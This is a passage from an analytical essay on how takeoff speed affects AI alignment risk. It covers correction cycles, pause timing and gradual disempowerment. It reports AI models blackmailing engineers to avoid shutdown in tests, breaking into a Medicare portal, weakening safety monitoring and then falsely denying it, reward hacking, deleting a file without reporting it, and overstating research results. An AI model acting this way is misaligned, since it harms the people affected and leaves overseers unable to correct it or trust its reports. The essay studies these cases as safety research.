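| None | Launch at once | 80% |
| 0.1% | Launch at once | 80% |
| 1% | 14.3 years | 69% |
| 10% | 13.8 years | 19% |
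| 50% | 4.6 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.9 years | 1% |
| 99% | 1.1 years | 0.5% |

The longest delay, about 20 years, comes when research reduces the risk by roughly 2.5% a year.

Delay still reduces risk in the top rows, where safety progress is slow, since even 0.1% a year adds up. An immediate launch is best there because Bostrom's model maximises the remaining lifespan of people alive today, many of whom would die during a long wait. He leaves future generations for a later analysis. Humanity's survival would matter much more if they were counted. In this basic model, someone who wanted only to minimise the chance of an AI catastrophe would keep waiting for as long as the risk kept falling.

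The best delay also depends heavily on how much people value the distant future. The basic model counts every year of life equally. If people instead value each year of life 3% less than the year before, the centuries they could gain from a successful launch become less attractive. With a starting risk of 80% and safety progress of 0.1% a year, this change raises the best delay from zero to 612 years, although alignment is just as difficult as before.

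## How long does it take to find and correct misalignment today?

Gan's, Binder's and Bostrom's models each assume a rate at which safety research lowers the danger. Past faults in AI systems can't establish that rate, but they give some idea of how long developers take to notice, explain and stop misbehaviour. Whether eighteen months is a long takeoff depends on whether a typical repair takes a week or a year.

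### The correction cycle

To correct a fault, somebody has to notice it, work out what causes it, fix it and check that the fix works. The length of this correction cycle is the sum of the four periods:

cycle length = time to notice + time to explain + time to fix + time to check

The number of cycles a window allows is then

number of cycles = length of window / cycle length

The time available to correct a fault runs from when a system first has it to the point of no return, so this time is usually shorter than the takeoff.

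Suppose the window is 18 months, and developers need two months to notice a fault, one to explain it, two to fix it and one to check the fix. The cycle takes six months, so they get three attempts. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of removing the fault, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5³, or about 88%. Doubling the window to 36 months allows six attempts and raises the chance to about 98%. Shortening the cycle to three months has the same effect without changing the takeoff. If the cycle takes 18 months, an 18-month window allows one attempt, with a 50% chance of success.

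Real attempts are not independent, because a team that misunderstands the cause of a fault may well fail twice for the same reason. Several teams can also work on different faults at once, so the number of cycles limits how often people can try again on one fault, not how many faults they can repair.

Much of the cycle of finding and correcting misalignment is currently slow because it takes researchers' time. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Yueh-Han, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a loop of proposing a method, running the experiment, and checking that the fix carries over to new situations without making the model less capable. As the title suggests, AI can already speed up that loop for some faults.

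### Four dated cases

The table below gives separate dates for when the developer detected a fault, told others about it, and corrected it. People often treat these three dates as one.

| Case | Fault appeared | Developer detected it | Disclosure | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4o flatters its users | 25 April 2025 | By 28 April 2025 | Visible to users at once; OpenAI's detailed explanation came on 2 May 2025 | Rollback began on 28 April 2025 |
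| Anthropic's Claude 4 blackmails people in fictional tests | During training, by May 2025 | During training, by May 2025 | Mid 2025 | Better test results from autumn 2025; detailed explanation on 8 May 2026 |
| An OpenAI agent breaks into an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | Mid August 2026 | To the government on 10 September 2026, to the public on 24 September | No known date |
| OpenAI agents weaken the company's safety monitoring | Before 20 October 2026 | Before 20 October 2026 | 20 October 2026 | OpenAI had no satisfying explanation when it disclosed the cases |

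The first repair was by far the fastest. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o, then a ChatGPT model, validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it. Users noticed the problem quickly, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025), and OpenAI could restore an earlier version without first understanding what had gone wrong.

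A rollback removes a faulty model from use, but the developer must still find a way to train the next one without the fault. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it would also refine its core training techniques and build more guardrails. AI developers have not eliminated sycophancy since. In November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen had a rate of 17.0% on the sycophancy test in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan.

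Noticing took much longer in the Medicare case, where the agent found a way to make a government server run its instructions through a public reporting page, without an account or password. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), OpenAI found the activity about eight weeks after it happened, while looking back through earlier training and testing, and took almost four more weeks to email the Australian agency responsible. The agency read the email the next day, told Australia's cyber intelligence agency four days after that, and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation before giving a full account, and that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

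The direct harm seems to have been small. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent reached both public and non-public files. *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence that it reached individual patients' records. Eight weeks was therefore soon enough this time, but it would be too late if an agent used those weeks to copy itself elsewhere.

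OpenAI was looking through its old records because its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. Without that incident, it might have taken even longer to find the Medicare breach. Sources quoted in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* said OpenAI didn't notice the Hugging Face break-in for a week, by which time the FBI already knew.

The October cases were hard to explain. OpenAI described two agents that had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, one of which then falsely denied having done so. The company thought the agents might simply have been too persistent in carrying out their tasks, which would be fairly benign, but it had no explanation it found satisfying. It could still restore the monitoring and restrict what agents can change. But without knowing the cause, it would struggle to tell whether a fix had removed the behaviour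 or only made it rarer in the situations somebody thought to test.

People can sometimes contain a fault much sooner than they can correct it. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had gone outside their task and acted against real people. It paused its riskiest tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that by 1 October the institute had tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the tests, and could resume most of them. This work took about two months and made the tests safer, but it did not change the model's inclination to act that way.

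A developer may also know about a fault and still not correct it before it does harm. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. The models were running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, and an outside company's test environment had been misconfigured. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month later, attributes the incidents partly to weak security and partly to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both faults in documents accompanying earlier models but hadn't yet removed them, so faster detection would not have helped much.

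### Correcting Claude's behaviour in fictional dilemmas

The Claude 4 case is the best documented of the four. Anthropic placed models from several companies in fictional situations where they could reach their goals only by doing harm. Some blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. In the original study, Anthropic concluded that safety training at the time did not reliably prevent such behaviour, though it knew of no cases outside tests.

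Anthropic noticed the fault quickly. Claude 4 was the first model family it assessed for alignment during training, and the assessment turned up this problem among several others. The problem took longer to explain, and *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that it was not clear at first what was causing the failures, or which remedies would work beyond the scenarios that researchers had found.

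Anthropic's researchers considered three explanations for the blackmail. Training in good behaviour might have accidentally encouraged it, bad habits might have spread from other parts of the training, or the safety training might have had gaps. They now think gaps were mostly responsible. Nearly all of the safety training was ordinary chats in which the model used no software tools. When the model had to act by itself inside a company, it seems to have fallen back on what it had learned from its original training text, which includes a lot of science fiction about badly behaved AI.

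Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in dilemmas similar to those in three tests. The model's rate of misbehaviour across the tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

But training on dilemmas like those in the tests did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits. The model had mostly learned how to behave in that kind of test, so the test had become less useful for detecting misalignment.

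The researchers got better results by training the model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. These conversations look much less like the tests, but they achieved the same improvement with one twenty-eighth as much data. The resulting model also did best on a broader assessment of misbehaviour. In another experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, combined with stories about AIs behaving well, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

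How long the correction took depends on what counts as a correction. Claude 4 came out in May 2025. According to the Jerusalem Post, Anthropic says its models have had perfect scores on these tests since Claude Haiku 4.5, which came out five months later, in October. But Haiku 4.5 is one of only two released models that Anthropic trained on dilemmas like those in the tests, so its perfect score is weak evidence of a correction. The other, Claude Sonnet 4.5, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did in situations very different from the tests. If Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025, counts as the correction, the cycle would be six months. The published explanation came almost a year after Claude 4.

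An eighteen-month window is long enough for three complete cycles of five or six months, but only one of almost a year. Even the longest of these figures may be too short. In a follow-up to the original study, Anthropic simulated other workplaces and found agents altering records and hiding a code change. It is partly a matter of definition whether these are new faults or another form of the old one, but a developer that wants a trustworthy agent has to correct them either way.

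### Repairs that do not carry over

The trouble with training on the test seems to be common. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey leads work at Anthropic on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Partly because of recent incidents, the team has shifted effort from a long-term programme to understand models fully towards finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour.

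If a repair might not carry over to new situations, checking it becomes the part of the cycle with no clear end. Developers can confirm in an afternoon that a model passes the test it used to fail, but finding out how it behaves in situations unlike any in its training takes much longer.

Instructions are also a quick but incomplete repair. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) told 22 models not to cheat on a set of cybersecurity tasks. With the strictest wording, which listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and a prompt against cheating made four of the models cheat more. Models also searched the web for solutions less and probed the test's infrastructure more, so a developer who monitored only web searches would have overestimated how well the repair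 worked.

Faults can also spread between agents while people are correcting them. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents that could see their teammates' submissions. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with no teammates' work to copy, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. A company running large teams of agents would therefore have to deal with every agent that saw the cheat, as well as the one it caught.

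Gray Swan's results suggest that time alone doesn't correct even a familiar fault like reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the scoring system without properly doing the job. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to free up storage space. It deleted a large file that another team was using and didn't report it. Gray Swan's test covers 20 models, and in December 2026 their cheating rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

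All these companies have known about reward hacking for years and have had the same amount of time to work on it. The differences in how often their models cheat presumably come from how they train them and how much they care about the problem. A forecaster who knew only how many months had passed could not have predicted whether a given model would cheat in 1% of runs or in most of them.

The low scores are good news, but an agent that cheats in 0.8% of runs would still cheat about 8,000 times a day if it handled a million similar tasks daily. A low rate on one set of scenarios also might not carry over to others, as it didn't for Claude Sonnet 4.5. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) relays the view that cheating on minor tasks is a warning about more serious ones. That seems reasonable, but the absence of minor cheating is weaker evidence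 that a model will behave well when more is at stake.

### Cycle length against AI progress

Whether a six-month cycle is slow also depends on how much AI changes in six months. METR measures the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model can complete half the time. On 20 November 2026 it reported that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months on its largely software tasks. If that rate continues, task length grows over a correction cycle by a factor of

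2^(cycle length in months / 3.6)

The table applies this rate to the intervals in the cases above. Progress may have been slower when those cases occurred, so the table shows the growth to expect if a cycle of the same length began now.

| Interval | Length | Growth in task length at the November 2026 rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update to start of rollback | 3 days | 1.02 times |
| Medicare breach to detection | About 8 weeks | 1.4 times |
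| Medicare breach to notice to the government | 84 days | 1.7 times |
| Claude 4 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 months | 3.2 times |
| Claude 4 to the published explanation | Almost 12 months | About 9 times |

A rollback that takes three days is finished while AI is still much the same as when the problem appeared. By the end of a year-long investigation, the newest models can do tasks about nine times as long as the faulty model could, so someone has to check whether the findings still apply to them.

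Task length doesn't measure danger, and a ninefold increase in it doesn't make alignment nine times as hard. A fix that addresses the cause of a fault might last through many doublings of task length. If Anthropic's safety training was inadequate because it contained no examples of agents using tools, adding them should help with later models too. A patch for one scenario, however, might stop working with the next release.

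By this comparison, a faster takeoff matters if the correction cycle doesn't shorten to match. Suppose takeoff halves the doubling time to 1.8 months while the correction cycle stays at six. Task length then grows tenfold during each cycle instead of about threefold. If the cycle also halves, to three months, growth per cycle is the same as before, so the faster takeoff makes no difference by this measure. The useful quantity is therefore the ratio of cycle length to doubling time, which depends on whether safety work speeds up along with everything else.

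Detection may be getting slower. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, written for the UK AI Security Institute, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, in some respects faster than the researchers had expected.

### Why the record may mislead

Faults in more capable systems may take longer to correct than those in the table, or may be impossible to correct. When OpenAI withdrew the faulty GPT-4o update, it had an older model that was good enough for its customers, and the faulty model did nothing to prevent the withdrawal. A company in the middle of a takeoff might depend on its newest AI for research, so returning to an older version could slow its work. An AI might also hide a fault deliberately. The agent that falsely denied weakening OpenAI's monitoring was caught, but a better liar would have taken longer to detect.

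In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Anthropic alignment researcher Evan Hubinger says he thinks most current language models are pretty well aligned but is still very worried about future ones. On that view, even a perfect record of quickly correcting misalignment today would not settle whether future models will be aligned.

The record could also be too pessimistic. Several of the incidents happened in cybersecurity tests where developers had removed a model's safeguards, so they are weak evidence of how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use. Companies might also put far more people on a fault that could cause a catastrophe than on one that embarrassed them.

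A more basic problem is that a fault enters the record only after somebody finds it, so a fault that no amount of testing would reveal never enters. Suppose ten faults appeared a year ago, and five take one month to notice while the other five take two years. A researcher who looks today sees only the first five and calculates an average of one month, but the average for all ten is twelve and a half months. Statisticians call this right truncation, and it makes detection look faster than it is, especially for recent models.

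Nolan (2026) reports in Fortune that a swarm of OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki earlier in 2026, in an incident that closely resembled the later attack on Hugging Face. Some employees had known about it for weeks, but OpenAI confirmed it only after Reuters reported it. Without that report, researchers outside the company could not have included the case in estimates of how long correction takes, or learned from it before the next incident.

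## Does it matter when in the takeoff the extra time comes?

The time available to correct a fault depends on how long AI spends at each level of capability, as well as on the takeoff's total length. In Gan's 18-month scenario, AI takes about 15 months to reach the midpoint of the capability index, which runs from the Automated Coder to Top-expert-dominating AI. It covers the second half in about three months, because compute has grown and better AI does better research. By the end, capability research runs 28 times as fast as at the start. A developer that needs six months to correct a fault could complete two corrections before the midpoint and none in the three months after it.

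The hazard starts at only 0.0047 a month, and three quarters of the total falls in the last three months. Gan assumes this concentration, but the acceleration alone would produce much of it. If equal gains in capability were equally dangerous, half the hazard would still fall in the last three months, because half the gains come then.

Suppose a company stretches this takeoff to 30 months by limiting capability research to 7.7% of its compute throughout. The risk then falls from 75% to 47%, and by Gan's equations about 11 of the 12 extra months come before the midpoint. If the company instead goes at full speed to the midpoint and slows down evenly from there, so that the second half takes 15 months instead of three, the same equations give a risk of about 86%, higher than the 75% with no slowdown.

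Both takeoffs last 30 months, with the same AI and the same rate of safety learning. The late slowdown is worse because the company spends an extra year running its most dangerous systems, and what it learns in that year comes too late to reduce risk in the first half. If danger came only from gains in capability and not from waiting, the risk would be 42% with the early slowdown and 58% with the late one.

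### Slowing down early or late

The AI Futures Project thinks it is better to slow down late in the takeoff than early. It argues that going too fast is more dangerous late in the takeoff, and that extra time is also more useful then because smarter AIs can help with alignment and governance. Its proposals for pacing AI companies include a rule that fixes how much compute they may use for capability research, but it criticises that rule for gaining most of its time at low capability levels.

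The project also considers another rule, under which companies could use only models at least nine months old to do AI research. This would slow progress more at high capability levels, where nine months makes a bigger difference. But the project still prefers its safety-case regime, which would let a company move quickly while that was safe and make it slow down when it wasn't.

The disagreement depends mainly on how much more productive safety research becomes as AI improves. Gan's main scenario assumes that this productivity stays constant, so a month's delay lowers cumulative hazard most at the start. The last column below shows how productive safety research would have to be, compared with the start, for a month's delay later on to lower cumulative hazard as much. The values follow from Gan's condition for a worthwhile delay, with the other hazards unchanged.

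| Month of the takeoff | Capability index | Hazard still ahead | Hazard of waiting a month | Productivity needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.39 | 0.002 | 1 |
| 12 | 0.29 | 1.23 | 0.018 | 1.3 times |
| 15.1 | 0.50 | 1.04 | 0.053 | 1.9 times |
| 17 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.18 | 5.3 times |

These thresholds are high but not absurd. With the same compute, AI in Gan's scenario does capability research about three times as fast at the midpoint as at the start, and more than five times as fast at month 17. If AI sped up safety research just as much, a month of delay would be worth more at each of the later dates than at the start. The AI Futures Project's argument is therefore strong if AI is as useful for alignment as for capability research, but much weaker otherwise.

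The case for starting early is stronger for longer pauses. Gan compares start dates for a year-long pause in which the company moves its compute from capability research to safety research. Starting immediately is best even if safety research becomes three times as productive over the takeoff, because a year of research at the start removes most of the later hazard and leaves less for better tools to remove. If instead half of the early knowledge goes out of date, the best start is month 2.1, but the gain over starting immediately is negligible.

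When both happen, the best time to start the pause is month 9.2. Waiting until then lowers the risk by 48 percentage points instead of 45. Month 9.2 is halfway through the takeoff, but by then AI has covered less than a fifth of the capability range. So even in the case most favourable to waiting, the best time to pause is well before the stage the AI Futures Project has in mind.

Gan also tries ten versions of the safety technology. An early pause with compute moved into safety lowers the risk in all of them, by 21 to 68 percentage points. The rule about older models, which adds most of its delay late, has effects ranging from a 12-point increase in risk to a 36-point decrease. Late delay works better if AI remains dangerous after the takeoff, because knowledge gained near the end then continues to protect people afterward.

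These results assume that the company keeps running its newest AI while it waits. Switching it off would remove most of the downside of a late delay, but researchers would also lose the AI's help, which was expected to make late research productive.

The AI Futures Project gives its own counterpoint, that spending more time at low capability levels could be better if a company can't stop rivals from stealing its models or distilling them (training their own models on the outputs). Rivals would have less to copy, and the company could use the time to improve its security before building anything more dangerous.

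Waiting for the right moment to slow down is also risky in practice, because AI may already have passed more dangerous milestones by the time everyone agrees that the Automated Coder has arrived. But slowing down sooner mostly delays the Automated Coder and lengthens the takeoff less. A forecaster who measures takeoff from that milestone would miss much of the added time, although safety researchers could use all of it.

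### Bostrom's phases

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a different argument for delaying late rather than early. In its basic model, research reduces the risk at a constant rate, but in another the rate changes once AGI exists. Bostrom sums up the result as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that AGI should be developed quickly, followed by a brief pause before it is widely used.

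| Phase | How long it lasts | Safety progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1: before AGI | 0, 5, 10 or 20 years, depending on the scenario | Moderate |
| 2a: just after AGI becomes available | Weeks to months | Very fast |
| 2b | About a year | Fast |
| 2c | Several years | About the same as in Phase 1 |
| 2d | Indefinitely | Very slow |

In Phase 1, researchers can study precursor systems and develop theories, but they don't know which design will produce AGI. Once AGI arrives, they can examine the real system, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. Bostrom calls the resulting jump in progress a "safety windfall". The windfall fades as researchers solve the easier problems.

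In Bostrom's model, the best pause after AGI lasts from a few months to a few years for a wide range of starting risks. If people can also choose how fast to reach AGI, it is often best to get there quickly. In one case, AGI would arrive in five years by default, but the best plan launches it after 1.3 years. Because people die during any delay, the best time to wait is when each month reduces risk the most.

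An example with illustrative rates shows how much depends on the windfall. Suppose the risk starts at 80% and falls by 10% a year in Phase 1. After AGI arrives, the developer pauses for 15 months. With a windfall, the risk falls at an annual rate of 90% for the first three months and 50% for the next twelve. Without one, it keeps falling at 10% a year.

| Time to AGI, before a 15-month pause | Risk at launch with a windfall | Risk at launch without one |
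|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 13% | 41% |
| 1 year | 20% | 63% |

At the death rate Bostrom uses, about 10% of people now alive would die in the four years that hurrying saves. Someone who wanted to live to see a successful launch would do slightly better by hurrying if there is a windfall, and much worse if there isn't. Someone who cared only about avoiding an AI catastrophe would prefer the slower route in both cases.

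The windfall might not appear. If the system can recognise tests and hide its goals, researchers may learn much less from access to it than they expect. There may also be no clear moment when the real system arrives. Bostrom acknowledges that AI may be deployed in many small steps instead of a single launch, though he expects the main considerations to still apply. In a gradual takeoff, researchers might get several small windfalls, each from a system that is soon replaced.

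Like Binder's model, this one counts AI catastrophe only at launch, so in both models studying the finished system is safe. But at the end of Gan's 18-month takeoff, just running the AI carries a hazard of about 0.6 a month. If the hazard stayed at that level, a month of study would carry a 45% chance of catastrophe. Bostrom's pause makes sense if developers can contain a system while they learn from it. If they can't, they need to do much of the work on weaker systems, even if that work goes more slowly.

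Finally, somebody has to carry out the pause. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use up its lead on a pause, but notes that nobody clearly leads now and that any lead is only a few months. A company that hurried to AGI and then found it couldn't risk stopping would have given up the slower progress of Phase 1 and got little of the windfall.

### Calendar time and research done

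A month late in the takeoff could be worth much more than an early one if AI did most of the research by then. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gives a small example from a pilot study. Participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI run faster, each with the help of one of two Claude models, assigned at random. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. By that measure, an hour of human work produced 1.8 times as much with Fable 5 as with Opus 4.6.

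The task suited AI well because anyone can measure how fast a program runs. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), explains why much of alignment is harder to automate. Capability researchers can often use a number to tell whether an idea worked. Empirical alignment research is more like ordinary science, where people have fairly reliable ways of judging experiments. Conceptual research is harder still, because people can evaluate it only by thinking about it, and they have a poor record of reaching agreement that way. An example is an argument about whether an AI's behaviour in tests predicts its behaviour when it could take over.

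Carlsmith is nevertheless hopeful. Developers need AI that can safely do alignment research at least as well as top human experts, and he thinks this is probably much easier to build than an aligned superintelligence. They could first automate empirical alignment research, then use a great deal of that research to improve their methods for checking the other kinds. He adds that the difficulty of checking results would also slow the automation of capability research, and that companies have commercial reasons to overcome it. But they might overcome it too late in the takeoff to leave enough time for alignment.

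Even honest and capable AI wouldn't speed up every part of a project equally. Suppose an alignment project takes a year, with eight months of coding and analysis, two months waiting for experiments and two months in which people check the results. If AI does the coding and analysis ten times as fast, the project takes 4.8 months, which is 2.5 times as fast. Even if coding and analysis took no time, the project would still take four months. If alignment research went 2.5 times as fast and capability research went five times as fast, researchers would complete half as much alignment work at each capability level as before.

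Work that has to happen in sequence creates a stricter limit. Cotton-Barratt and Ord expected the amount of safety work to matter more than this limit, but they were thinking of a slow takeoff. Copies of an AI let a company study many questions in parallel, and AIs that think faster can shorten each chain of reasoning. But suppose five experiments each need a three-month training run, and researchers need the results of each to design the next. The sequence would take at least 15 months, which would fit before the midpoint of Gan's takeoff but not in the three months after it, even with a million AI researchers. More compute might shorten the runs, if the company could spare it.

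A month of AI research may also contain less progress than it seems to. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked AI agents to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. In the human method, an AI teaches itself from its previous mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had never seen the method, achieved 15% and 2% of its gain, respectively, after experiments costing thousands of dollars. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the method and still didn't fully solve the task.

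This is one invention, and models have been improving quickly, so the result is weak evidence of what AI will be able to do later in a takeoff. The agents' reports are more worrying for alignment because they overstated what the agents had achieved. Epoch could discover this by measuring performance, but a safety team that asked an AI whether its successor was trustworthy would have no comparable measurement for checking the answer.

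This could cause a disaster even if the AI isn't scheming. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI agents that aren't trying to sabotage the research could still produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments, because many alignment tasks are hard to supervise. Developers might then release a misaligned AI by accident. Scheming agents could also sabotage their work or hold back good research they are capable of doing.

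Human checking can't easily keep up with AI-produced research. Suppose AI produces 100 safety studies a month, 10% of them have a serious flaw, and people have time to check 20. About eight flawed studies would go unchecked each month, or 96 in a year. Tripling the output to 300 studies would leave about 28 flawed ones unchecked each month. The company would also have more good research, but would find it harder to know which results to rely on. An AI that could reliably check the studies would solve much of this problem, but the company would first have to establish its reliability.

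Two takeoffs can have the same length and contain the same amount of safety research, yet still differ in important ways. Consider two takeoffs of three years. In one, safety research goes at its present speed for 30 months, then five times as fast for the last six. In the other, it goes at its present speed for 12 months, then twice as fast for 24. Each contains as much research as people would do in 60 months at the present speed. But people have only six months in the first takeoff to run experiments on advanced AI and check work done with it, compared with two years in the second. They are also exposed for that much longer to whatever danger the AI poses.

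## Can a longer takeoff raise the risk?

The simplest way a longer takeoff can raise alignment risk is through state hazard, which builds up for as long as companies run imperfectly aligned AI. In Gan's equations, this hazard makes a longer takeoff riskier overall only when the AI in use is already very dangerous or safety research achieves little.

Gan's model may understate exposure, since its state hazard depends on how capable AI is and not on how widely people use it. In a long takeoff, companies have years to connect AI to power grids, payment systems and laboratories. If capability stays fixed for three years and the state hazard is 0.5% a month, the chance of catastrophe is about 16%. If the hazard instead starts there and doubles each year because people give AI more access, the chance is about 34%. A misaligned AI that was waiting for an opportunity could also use the time to win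 people's trust or influence how they train its successors. Developers can prevent some of this by restricting AI's access, however long the takeoff lasts.

### More developers

A longer takeoff also gives more developers time to build dangerous systems. If each of n developers has an independent probability p of losing control of a misaligned system, the probability that at least one of them does is

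1 − (1 − p)^n

If each developer has an independent 10% chance of failure, the chance that at least one fails is 10% with one developer, 41% with five and 65% with ten. Five developers would each have to reduce their chance of failure to about 2% for their combined risk to match that of one developer at 10%.

However, one developer's failure need not be a catastrophe for everyone. Cotton-Barratt and Ord saw this as an advantage of having several developers. Suppose five developers each have a 10% chance of failure, and the other developers' aligned AIs could contain four out of five runaway systems. The combined risk of catastrophe would be 9.6%, slightly lower than the 10% risk from a single developer whose failure nobody could contain.

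A 2020 analysis of takeoff speeds on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, gives reasons to doubt the common assumption that the first aligned superhuman AI will stop anyone from building a misaligned one. An AI that respected human independence and scientific curiosity might let people go on experimenting. People might also be tempted to adjust the goals of an AI that already worked, and accidentally make it misaligned. The analysis still predicts that people would be better off than if misaligned AI came first, because the aligned AIs might defend them or bargain on their behalf.

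Developers who train AI in similar ways may fail for the same reason. This makes it less likely that at least one of them fails than if their failures were independent, but if one does, the others' AIs may not help contain its AI. Competition could also make each developer more likely to fail. If safety added 1% to the cost of a system, most companies would probably pay for it, but if it added 50%, a company in a close race might not. So a longer takeoff can increase alignment risk by adding developers, but only if containment is weak or the race makes each of them less careful.

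### Harmless experience

The 2020 analysis also considers how people would react to years of useful AI. They might come to treat it like nuclear power, which everyone knows needs extensive safety measures. The author thought it more plausible that they would dismiss warnings as alarmist, because each more capable system that caused no catastrophe would seem to show that none was coming.

A record of releases without a catastrophe is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. After thirty such releases, the risk per release could still be as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence. That bound also assumes that the next AI is no more dangerous than the earlier ones, which may well be false if capability keeps rising.

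For comparison, the analysis cites two cases in which people feared that a new technology might cause a global catastrophe. Scientists working on the first atomic bomb asked whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and others asked whether experiments at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, could be dangerous. In both cases experts took the fear seriously and concluded that there was no real danger, and the project went ahead. It isn't clear that either project would have stopped if the answer had been less definite.

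Both cases resemble a fast takeoff, because there was one obvious step to examine before anyone took it. In a slow takeoff, researchers might take many small steps without carefully evaluating each one. A developer could easily accept a 0.5% risk at each step, but sixty such steps carry a total risk of 26%.

By the time people recognised the danger, they might also depend on AI too much to give it up. The author found that when societies abandoned technologies, it was mostly because the harm was visible or they had little to lose. The pesticide DDT nearly wiped out several bird species, for example, and airships were already losing out to aeroplanes. Societies would have much more to lose by abandoning AI late in a takeoff.

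Despite these worries, the author concludes that a slow takeoff is safer overall. The less an AI differs from one known to be safe, the less likely it is to be suddenly catastrophic, and engineers can reason more easily about familiar systems. A fast takeoff may also leave the outcome to one small team, whereas in a slow one outsiders are more likely to notice a dangerous project and intervene. The author thinks some of these benefits would require competent institutions or luck.

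OpenAI's pause in training and the *Pacing the Frontier* letter show that experience with AI so far has not been harmless enough to make everyone complacent. Complacency reduces the value of extra time, but it makes a long takeoff worse than a short one only if the resulting carelessness adds more risk than the extra research removes.

### Influence lost without a takeover

People could also lose control of their future without any AI seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they need people to function. People influence these systems explicitly, through voting and consumer choice, and implicitly, because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. In the United States, about 60% of GDP has gone to labour for over a century,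 and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. If AI replaces human labour, most people lose their leverage as workers and the income that lets them influence the economy as consumers.

Competition would push institutions in this direction even if nobody wanted the result. A company that insisted on close human oversight could lose to one that let AI decide, and countries would face similar pressure from their rivals. For a while the change might look like a success, with a growing economy, less crime and better public services.

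Fixing the problem in one area could also make it worse in another. For example, if a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income, people can live without wages, but they depend on a government that no longer depends on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues think this kind of interaction could make the loss of influence effectively irreversible.

The change might also begin before AI can work alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will first face competition from teams of humans and AIs, which could win by being more efficient while producing work that reflects human values less well. In armed forces, the loss of control may be too subtle to detect until people have already given up their authority, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

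Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include feedback that worsens the problem but omit feedback that would slow it. People interpret what happens to them, form movements and fight back, so AI's spread could stall, reverse or provoke major conflict. This makes a steady loss of human power less likely. But people have to resist while they still have leverage, since a strike achieves little against an employer that no longer needs workers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have also permanently lost every realistic means of regaining their influence.

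Gradual disempowerment is a good reason not to assume that a slow takeoff is safe, but it is only weak evidence that a fast one would be safer. AI would create the same incentives to replace people after a fast takeoff, and people would have had less time to organise. Much of the loss of human influence might also happen after takeoff. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who gives a 50% chance that, after AGI is developed, humanity gradually cedes control to it in a way that leads to extinction.

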